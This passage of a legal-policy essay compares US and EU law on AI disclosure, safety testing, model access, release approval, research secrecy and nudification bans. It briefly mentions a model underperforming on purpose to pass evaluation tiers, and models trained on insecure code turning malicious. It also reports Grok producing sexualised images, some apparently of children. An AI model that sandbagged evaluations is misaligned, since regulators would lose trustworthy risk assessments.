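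xAI's own choices are informative here. When it signed only the Code's safety chapter, in July 2025, it called the copyright provisions "over-reach". Five months later it sued over training data in California. The company's safety framework carries the date 30 December 2025, a day after it filed that suit. So it agreed to send a European regulator its assessments of severe risk, which are full of judgments, while fighting a duty to publish facts about its data.

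Companies have a business reason to resist disclosing training data more than risk reports. Training data is valuable to competitors, while a risk assessment that a regulator keeps confidential reveals little to them. But the duties that companies most want to escape are often the ones with the firmest constitutional footing in the United States, and courts are more likely to strike down requirements for the risk reports that companies accept fairly readily. A shared standard on risk reports may therefore last for some time in America because the largest developers have no strong reason to sue, though a single company with such a reason could challenge it.

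### What is likely to survive

| What the developer must disclose | To whom | Ninth Circuit | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about its own product or past incidents | Regulator | Stands | Stands |
| Facts about its own product or past incidents | Public | Probably stands, unless it exposes trade secrets | Stands, with redactions |
| Judgments about future risk | Regulator | Slightly better than even | Stands |
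| Judgments about future risk | Public | About even for catastrophic risk, worse on politically divisive subjects | Stands, with redactions |

The difference between facts and judgments matters most in America. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the climate ruling applied that distinction to two laws on the same subject on the same day. The evidence that the recipient matters is weaker. The Ninth Circuit has said that the First Amendment still applies to confidential reports, and Oregon's price reports survived mostly because of their content. Requiring reports to go only to a regulator still helps a state, because it removes most of the trade secret problem and lets the state argue under strict scrutiny that it chose a narrower rule than publication.

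It is not always clear whether a disclosure states a fact or a judgment. "The model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests" looks like a fact, but it depends on someone's judgment about which requests were dangerous. Judges can therefore emphasize the judgment or the number, depending on whether they want to strike down a reporting duty or uphold it.

The xAI decision will be the first real test of these predictions for an AI law. If the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to a requirement to publish a general summary of training data, duties to publish plain facts would be much less safe than the table suggests, and only duties to report to regulators would still look safe.

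## Required evaluations and approval before release

The safety reports that California and the EU require describe the results of model evaluations, so a government that cares about the reports also has reason to regulate the tests. It can require a developer to test its model, give officials access to it, or wait for permission before releasing it. Each duty takes more control from the company than the last. An EU court would apply the same four-part proportionality test to all three, while an American court would turn to a different part of the Constitution for each.

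### Testing under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Code of Practice also requires tests to target specific risks, meet a high scientific standard and match the way the developer expects people to use the model. In most cases, companies that sign the Code must also bring in outside evaluators.

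Neither text specifies how much testing is enough, but the principle of proportionality, which binds EU officials as well as lawmakers, limits what the Commission's AI Office can demand. If the office made a company spend €10 million on a test that revealed little more than a €100,000 one, the company could ask the EU's courts to annul the demand.

The judges would give the office some leeway. In a 1991 case about whether a Munich university could import an electron microscope duty-free, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion in complex technical matters. But the university won, partly because the Commission had never given it a chance to make its case.

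### How much testing is proportionate?

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., *Science*, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. It adapts the suitability, necessity and balancing steps of proportionality review for a regulator to apply to its own demands. The regulator weighs the burden on the company whether or not that burden limits anyone's rights. The two lead authors work at the AI Office, which ran the workshops behind the article, but they write in a personal capacity.

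An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, and the authors suggest four criteria for judging that:

- It is realistic, so the model faces conditions like those outside the laboratory, such as messy inputs and missing information.
- It is sensitive enough to pick up meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes is useless for this, and so is one that every model fails.
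- It is specific to the risk, for example because it measures a skill that a real attack requires.
- It is rigorous, meaning that it measures what its designers intended and does so reliably.

An evaluation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the authors would decide case by case how much is enough.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with a smaller burden. The burden includes the cost of building and running the test and how much it intrudes, for instance by exposing sensitive parts of the model or interrupting the service. If the regulator plots all available evaluations by burden and information, the necessary ones form a Pareto frontier, a line along which getting more information requires accepting a larger burden.

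A judge's necessity test is more demanding because the judge takes the law's aim as fixed. Among evaluations that reveal as much as possible for their cost, a cheap one that reveals a little and an expensive one that reveals a lot can both count as necessary. The test therefore rules out only evaluations that cost more than they need to for what they reveal.

The regulator therefore makes nearly all of the real decision in balancing, when it chooses a point on the frontier. Under the proposal, it would consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how confident anyone can be in those estimates, and how large the company is. It would be less sympathetic to a company that created its own difficulties, for example by leaving too little time before a launch.

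The paper recommends testing in tiers. Evaluators start with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails a simplified task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and they can stop. If it does well or the result is unclear, they move on to longer and more realistic tasks until they are confident about the risk. Similarly, under the Code of Practice, the results of simpler tests determine whether a developer must run more demanding ones.

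### An example with three hacking tests

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing sets of tests.

HonestCyberEval shows the model the code that contains planted flaws. It is cheap and easy to set up. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but failure is informative. BountyBench is closer to what security experts do and covers more stages of an attack, so it distinguishes better between strong and weak models. However, evaluators must set up several systems to run it. CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, which makes its results the most statistically reliable. It also seems to be the most expensive.

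The paper concludes that each set includes some necessary evaluations, because neither of the other two sets could provide the same information for less. It gives no figures, so the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method. In this example, an evaluation must provide at least 30 points of information to be suitable.

| Evaluation | Information (0–100) | Burden (€ thousand) | Result |
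|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz about hacking | 15 | 5 | Unsuitable |
| HonestCyberEval | 45 | 40 | On the frontier |
| BountyBench, a few tasks | 40 | 120 | Unnecessary, because HonestCyberEval reveals more for less |
| BountyBench, all tasks | 65 | 200 | On the frontier |
| CyberGym, a few tasks | 60 | 300 | Unnecessary, because the full BountyBench reveals more for less |
| CyberGym, all tasks | 90 | 900 | On the frontier |

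Three evaluations remain for the balancing step. Moving from HonestCyberEval to the full BountyBench costs €8,000 for each extra point of information, and moving on to the full CyberGym costs €28,000 a point. The extra spending may be justified for a model that could shut down a hospital but not for one that can barely write code.

Suppose the regulator supervises ten models. All ten take HonestCyberEval, three do well enough to need BountyBench, and one of those goes on to CyberGym. Tiered testing then costs €1.9 million in total, compared with €9 million for running the full CyberGym on every model.

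The saving depends on failure meaning that the model can't do the task. A dangerous model might also fail because the testers prompted it badly or because it underperformed on purpose, and the tiers would then clear it at the cheapest stage. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably pass the early tests easily, so tiers would mostly help companies with weaker models.

The paper acknowledges several unsolved problems. Nobody knows how much information makes a test suitable. Nobody has a method for deciding whether a more realistic test and a more rigorous one are equally informative, and a single scale like the one in the table doesn't exist. Researchers also need ways to make tests cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. Even if these problems were solved, the final choice would require a "normative judgment". The example also leaves out some kinds of attack, including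 breaking encryption, which by December had become a serious worry for the US government.

Without an agreed way to measure how informative a test is, a company would struggle to prove in court that a cheaper test was equally informative. This would mostly help the EU's AI Office. The court would then turn to balancing, where the office would lose only if the test's burden clearly outweighed its benefit. Proportionality review would still give the company something specific to argue about, which an American company would often lack.

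### A duty to test in the United States

No federal law requires developers to test frontier models. California comes closest by requiring the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. Suppose Congress required a hacking evaluation for every new frontier model.

An American court would probably treat required evaluations as regulation of conduct. The law already requires carmakers to run crash tests and drug companies to run trials, and nobody regards a crash test as compelled speech. Rational-basis review would then apply, and a company couldn't defeat the law by pointing to a cheaper test. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar argument about safety laws generally, holding that they regulate what models do rather than what they express. In one of the rulings that Mark and Scher collect,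 the court let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor, despite his argument that code is speech.

Mark and Scher also give two reasons a court might disagree. One is the argument from the release-ban example, that a test of what a model writes depends on the content of speech. The other is that safety training can affect unrelated answers. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Both arguments are much stronger against a law that requires a model to pass a test than against one that only requires the developer to run it, because running a test does not change what the model tells people.

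The company would have more grounds to challenge the rule if an agency wrote it instead of Congress. Since 2024, judges have decided for themselves what a statute allows an agency to do instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable interpretation. An agency must also explain its choices, and a court can strike down a rule that ignores an obvious cheaper option. Mark and Scher worry most about speed, because writing a federal rule often takes years and a hacking test can be out of date in months. Congress could reduce this problem by writing the duty to test into the statute and letting the agency update the list of tests quickly.

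### Giving officials access to the model

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

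In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the owner. Inspectors can get such a warrant easily, without suspecting a violation, by showing that a neutral inspection plan selected the business.

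The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. The court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to the police on demand, because an owner who refused could be jailed without first getting a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. AI companies would have difficulty qualifying as a closely regulated industry because they face so few regulations. A law on access to models should therefore give the company notice and a quick way to object.

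Four days before *Patel*, the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar question the other way. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, complained that Commission officials had searched its offices without a court's permission. The court held that they didn't need permission if judges could review the search thoroughly afterwards. Deutsche Bahn still won part of its case, because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion that the search order did not cover. For access to an AI model, the difference is a short delay in America.

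Trade secrets raise a harder problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish the safety data it had submitted and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. From 1972 to 1978 the law had guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew by then how the agency could use them and submitted them anyway to get a licence to sell pesticides.

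That suggests the rules should tell developers, before they hand anything over, who will see it and for what purpose. But in 2015 the court limited *Monsanto* in a case about raisins. The government had demanded part of farmers' crops and argued that they were free to leave the raisin business. The court replied that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special privilege that the government grants. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon seems closer to the pesticide, though a company would certainly cite the raisin case. Even if the company won, it would usually receive money and the inspections would continue.

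Access is also the duty companies have accepted most readily. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the US government's AI testing centre examine models before release, without any law requiring it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that vetting before release gives an administration leverage to extract concessions from companies, including on what a model may tell people.

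### Waiting for permission

The EU has no general approval requirement for frontier models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. After release, the AI Office can ask the developer to reduce a risk, and if necessary it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. These powers work well while the model is only on the developer's servers, but badly once its weights are on thousands of other computers.

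In the United States, a requirement to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers what the company wants to release. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication, and courts presume it unconstitutional. An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system, which can be lawful if it includes certain safeguards.

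The safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state prosecuted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. All nine justices voted to overturn his conviction. They objected that the cinema had to prove its case, that the film stayed banned while it did, and that nothing guaranteed a prompt ruling from a judge. Combining *Freedman* with later cases, Mark and Scher list four requirements: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

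*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) expects approval rules for AI models to meet these requirements fairly naturally, since such rules would set out clear standards and a regular process. This seems too optimistic about the burden of proof. The paper draws on the US systems for approving drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which all require the applicant to show that the product is safe. That requirement is most of the appeal of such a system for frontier AI, where nobody may know whether a model is safe. Under *Freedman*, the regulator would have to allow the model's release unless it could prove the danger, so uncertainty would favour the company. The paper presents its analysis as a starting point for further work, and the burden of proof is one issue that needs it.

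The *Freedman* safeguards are unnecessary if a court considers the tests content-neutral. If it decides that releasing a model isn't speech at all, the company is left mainly with a right to fair procedure, and Congress could put the burden of proof on the developer. Vagle advises including the speech safeguards regardless. That is sensible for clear standards, deadlines and access to a judge, which are easy for the government to provide. Bearing the burden of proof is much harder, so lawmakers might reasonably risk leaving that safeguard out.

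Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If it passes, its chances in court will depend on details such as whether it sets published thresholds and what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Automatic approval after a fixed period would considerably improve those chances.

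Some countries that use proportionality review still ban prior censorship outright. Germany's constitution says that "there shall be no censorship", and its courts read this as a ban on requiring people to submit work to the state before publishing it, with no balancing against other interests. South Korea's constitution also forbids licensing and censorship of speech, and its Constitutional Court used that clause to strike down advance review of films in 1996 and of advertisements for health supplements in 2018. A law that made approval of an AI model depend on what it tells people could therefore run into a categorical ban in Germany or South Korea, much as it could in the United States. A law that required testing only for whether the model can break into computers would be legally safer in all three countries.

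### What Washington did in 2026

While Congress debated, the US government started controlling releases without a licensing law. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

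Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days. At the government's request, OpenAI then initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) argues that the GPT-5.6 case showed Anthropic had not been an exception.

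An article in Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. The administration avoided this problem by relying on an existing statute. Export control law lets the Commerce Department act quickly and exempts it from most of the court review that agencies ordinarily face, so a company has few legal options other than a constitutional claim.

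Such a claim would have some chance of success. Daniel Bernstein won his 1999 encryption case because the export licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The ruling isn't binding, but its reasoning fits the June order well. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no automatic route to a judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary version of licensing, and notes that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

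The framework remains secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

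There is good reason to keep a hacking test secret, since a public one would show attackers what to work on and let developers train for it. But a classified threshold could hardly count as a clear standard if the framework became compulsory. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests using the threshold, public or secret, only as a screen that leads to a fuller assessment. A mistaken threshold would then do less harm, and the government could publish the standard it uses to decide whether to stop a release.

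The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The United States' informal control is therefore strongest over models that a company can withdraw at any time, and the framework gives it no control over open models, which nobody can withdraw.

### Limits on publishing dangerous research

A ban on publishing research is harder to defend than a ban on releasing a model, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. In the Pentagon Papers case, which the newspapers won, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". American lawyers generally treat this as the test for a ban on publication.

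The only well-known case that the government won on similar facts is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act treats such information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a rule known as "born secret". Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly blocking it would seriously harm free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war and end everyone's rights. In effect, he balanced the two interests, and he relied more on the size of the possible harm than on its likelihood. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher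 court could rule.

Europe's best-known case ended similarly. In the 1980s, British courts stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban for the period before the book came out in the United States, but found that continuing it afterward violated free expression because the contents were no longer secret. In both the United States and Europe, then, a ban on information lasts only as long as the information stays secret, and governments can't keep it secret for long when several groups are working on the same problem.

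Scientists have sometimes voluntarily kept dangerous results secret. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear research before the United States entered the Second World War. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never got enough. In cryptography, a committee of academics recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing, and some did.

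*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with an AI model, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the most widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. Later findings did affect encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI write that they reported these weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and will not publish their methods.

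The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause and adds that it is unclear whether all the companies did. The NSA has pushed back on these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

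A request is not a prior restraint, and companies that agree with it have no reason to sue, but pressure can still be unlawful. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers followed up. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. A company that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models for 19 days might well question whether an NSA request was voluntary.

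If the government ordered a pause, its own statement would weaken its case. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which is almost a concession under Stewart's test. The government would have a stronger case against a single paper that explained how to break encryption that banks still use.

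A proportionality court would probably distinguish the same two cases. Under Alexy's formula, stopping an entire field of research is a serious interference with scientific freedom (4). The danger is also serious (4), but the claim that further research would cause it is only plausible (1/2). The ratio is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, so the right prevails. Delaying one working attack until banks have replaced the weak encryption is a moderate interference (2), and the evidence of danger would be reliable (1). The ratio is 2 / (4 × 1) = 0.5, so the court would uphold the delay. Both kinds of court would have to consider whether other researchers will find the same attack anyway. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

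### What is likely to hold

| Duty | United States | Courts that use proportionality review |
|---|---|---|
| Run specified tests | Stands if Congress requires it; an agency needs clear authority | Stands unless the burden is plainly excessive |
| Give officials access | Stands if the company can object first and knows who will see its data | Stands |
| Wait for approval before release | Stands if release isn't speech; otherwise about even, and better with the *Freedman* safeguards | Probably stands for tests of dangerous abilities; probably falls in Germany and South Korea if officials review what a model tells people |
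| Keep research unpublished | Falls unless the harm is immediate and nearly certain | A short delay may stand; a general ban probably falls |

The prediction about required testing is the firmest because it follows from how courts treat ordinary product safety rules. The prediction about approval is little better than a guess because it depends on whether releasing a model is speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

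If testing duties hold in both places, a developer will want to run each test once. The legal pressure to allow this comes mainly from the EU. If a company has already run an equally good hacking test for the American government, repeating it for the EU adds burden but hardly any information, so the repeat fails the necessity step that Mougan and colleagues describe. American law has no such rule for a duty that Congress imposes, but it allows agencies to use foreign results. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already considers drug trials from abroad if they meet its standards. However, an American agency generally can't let an outside body make its decisions without permission from Congress, as an appeals court held in a 2004 case about telephone regulation.

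A regulator could therefore rely on another regulator's evidence but would still have to reach its own decision. Trade secrets need not prevent this, because the company can send its results to both governments itself, which avoids most of the *Monsanto* problem.

Secrecy is the more serious obstacle. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the administration knows whether the American framework forbids developers to share models with foreign governments. Even if sharing is allowed, the AI Office could hardly justify a fine or a withdrawal with a score from a classified American test, because the company has a right to see the evidence against it and the EU's judges would want to know what the score meant. Regulators will probably rely on shared results first from published tests for biological and chemical risks, and last for hacking, where the United States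 has put its benchmark under the control of an intelligence agency.

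## Rules on what models may produce

Governments can share a hacking test because they mostly agree on what counts as a break-in, but they agree much less about which words and pictures are harmful. The bans on undressing tools come close to a natural experiment on content rules. In 2026 the EU and Minnesota both set out to stop AI companies from offering fake nude pictures of real people, and xAI, whose Grok image tool had caused much of the alarm, faced both laws.

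### The EU and Minnesota texts

The European Commission had not proposed a ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The new prohibition in Article 5 of the AI Act covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A developer breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatedly makes it and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.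 Negotiators wrote the part about safeguards to spare general-purpose models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. A recital quoted by Agence Europe lists the body parts that count, including the genitals and "exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts".

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* is shorter and harsher. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means adding an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the identifiable person. Intimate parts include the groin, inner thigh and breast, without specifying the person's sex. The law exempts tools that need substantial technical or artistic skill, such as an ordinary photo editor. The state can seek up to $500,000 for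 each unlawful access, download or use, and the person in the picture can sue for up to three times the damage suffered.

The Minnesota law has no exception for consent, and it applies whether or not the company knew about the picture or tried to prevent it. A hundred pictures that got past a company's filters could cost it $50 million.

### X.AI v. Ellison

Only one of the 198 Minnesota legislators who voted on the bill opposed it. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July and a longer injunction on 4 September.

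A company that wants a judge to suspend a law during a lawsuit has to show that it will probably win and that it would suffer harm that money can't repair if the law stayed in force. The judge also considers the balance of harms and the public interest. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that Judge Frank refused to suspend the law for lack of urgent harm and left the First Amendment question open. But he also compared the harms, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as writing that the balance "tips steeply in favor of the State". American judges therefore do a kind of balancing when deciding whether to suspend a speech law, even though they are not supposed to do it when deciding whether the law is valid.

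xAI appealed the same day. The US Justice Department had already filed in its support, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended the law in a single sentence without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Since xAI had to show that it would probably win, the order hints that the judges doubt the law. It is weak evidence, though, because nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded them.

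The first of xAI's two main arguments is overbreadth, a doctrine that lets someone challenge a whole law if too many of its applications violate the First Amendment compared with its legitimate ones. xAI says the law would cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire. One of its examples, according to Gizmodo, is an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The law also covers a woman who edits a picture of herself.

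The second argument concerns state of mind. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law didn't require that he knew what was in it. The court reasoned that a seller who is liable for every page will stock only books he has read, so the public loses lawful books too. xAI similarly told the trial court that the penalties left it "no practical choice but to restrict" its editing features, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. Law professor Jeff Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies need before they become liable (*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026).

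The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responds in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Grok's image tool is a product, that the law regulates one of its features, and that any speech belongs to the users. The office argues that xAI can't speak for those users because the company bans them for making these pictures and has sued some of them. It says that satirical pictures nobody would take for real fall outside the law's definition, and that anyone who wants a realistic one can make it by hand. It also argues that xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are numerous compared with its legitimate ones, and that the company gave no figures.

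The missing figures are the state's best point, since the Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *Moody*. The argument about making the picture by hand is much weaker. A realistic fake humiliates its victim just as badly if someone made it in a photo editor, so the exemption leaves some of the harm in place. In *Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court treated revenge porn as protected speech and upheld the law on sharing it because legislators had written it narrowly. That law applied only if the person sharing an image knew, or should have known, that the subject did not consent, and it listed exemptions. The state's lawyers cite the ruling as if it had put revenge porn outside the First Amendment. Techdirt calls it a "clear roadmap" that the legislature ignored.

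### Privacy, dignity and free speech

Minnesota legislators heard from three women whose trusted friend had turned pictures of them and dozens of others into pornography. One of the women missed two months of work and went into debt. According to an estimate in the legislative record, Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after xAI launched an editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. More than half of victims don't know who made the pictures, so they can sue only the company behind the tool.

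These tools can also silence people. A British member of parliament who had criticised Musk sued xAI after Grok users made fake images of her "being chlorophormed and prepared for sexual assault", in the words of the state's brief. Women who expect such treatment have a reason to stay out of public debate, or at least to keep their photographs off the internet. A court that considers only the toolmaker's speech overlooks this effect on women's speech.

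Few opponents of the law deny the harm. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota backed an early version of the bill but opposed the final one. It believes the First Amendment protects the creation of the technology, but it wants victims to have remedies like those for defamation. Critics would rather punish the people who make or share the pictures. Minnesota has banned sharing sexual deepfakes without consent since 2023, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a complaint.

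The state holds that the harm occurs as soon as a stranger has the picture. On that view, only a rule for the toolmaker comes early enough to prevent it. If the harm instead occurs on publication, laws about sharing can deal with most of it, but there is still a practical reason to regulate the tool, because the police often can't find the person who used it.

### Each text under each method

The two laws differ in their wording as well as in the courts that review them, so the October order can't show that the American method caused the different results. Considering how each kind of court would rule on each law separates the effects of wording and review method.

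| | EU text | Minnesota text | Where the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Makes the picture lawful | Makes no difference | Both methods |
| Reasonable safeguards | Protect a developer whose tool has other purposes | No defence | Mainly the US |
| Body parts | A short list | Also the groin, the inner thigh and any breast | Mainly the US |
| Tools that need skill | Covered if they use AI | Exempt | Mainly the US, where it helps the state call this a product rule |
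| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500,000 per use, with no overall limit | Mainly proportionality review |

The EU text would easily pass proportionality review in the EU. Protecting people's privacy and dignity is a legitimate aim. A rule without the part about safeguards would burden developers more, and one limited to purpose-built apps would leave out Grok. On Alexy's scale, the interference with an ordinary developer is light (1), the harm to victims is serious (4) and the evidence is reliable (1), so the ratio of interference to harm is 1/4, which favours the rule.

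Minnesota's text would be harder to defend at the necessity step. xAI would propose the same ban with an exception for consent. The state could reply that an app can't check whether the woman in a photograph agreed, so an abuser would falsely claim that she had. A German court might accept that reply, because the milder rule would not work equally well. A Canadian court probably would not, since it asks only whether the alternative would substantially achieve the aim.

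If the judges reached the balancing stage, the result would depend on which case they considered. For most pictures, the interference is moderate (2) and the harm is serious (4), so the ratio of interference to harm is 0.5 and the ban stands. For an adult who wants to edit a picture of herself, the interference is still moderate (2) but the harm to anyone else is light at most (1), so the ratio is 2 and her right prevails.

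Courts that use proportionality review can often narrow an overbroad law instead of striking it down. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on possessing child pornography but read two exceptions into it, one of them for written or drawn material that someone makes alone and keeps private. A Canadian court could similarly add a consent exception to a law like Minnesota's. American federal judges can't rewrite a state statute and must apply it as the state's highest court reads it, which is why Ellison's lawyers suggested sending any doubt about the definition to the Minnesota Supreme Court. That court could also read "allow" to require that a company was at least careless. Without such a reading, a federal judge who finds the law overbroad may block all of it, including the parts about children.

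Liability without fault would trouble an EU court less than an American one. In *Hansen* (1990), the Court of Justice accepted a fine on an employer whose driver had driven for too long, although the employer had done nothing wrong. But in *Urbán* (2012), it objected to a Hungarian fine that was the same for trivial and serious record-keeping mistakes by drivers. Minnesota's $500,000 penalty is a maximum, so a judge could avoid that problem by setting smaller penalties for minor violations.

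The EU text seems slightly more likely than not to survive in an American court. A judge would probably call it content-based, since it depends on what a picture shows, but its consent rule, realism requirement and safeguards make it similar to the law that survived strict scrutiny in *Casillas*. Minnesota's text would probably survive only if judges accepted that it regulates a product. If these estimates are right, the wording of the laws explains at least as much of the difference as the method of review does.

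### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a satirist, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. Elon Musk shared it, and California's governor promised to make such videos illegal. The state passed two laws that September. AB 2839 let people sue anyone who, in the 120 days before an election, distributed a deceptive deepfake likely to harm a candidate, if they did so knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The law allowed satire only if it carried a prominent label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material.

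Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks and called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, he struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds and AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839 and found that the state had less restrictive options, such as answering a false video with a true one. The required label did not make the law constitutional either, because it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

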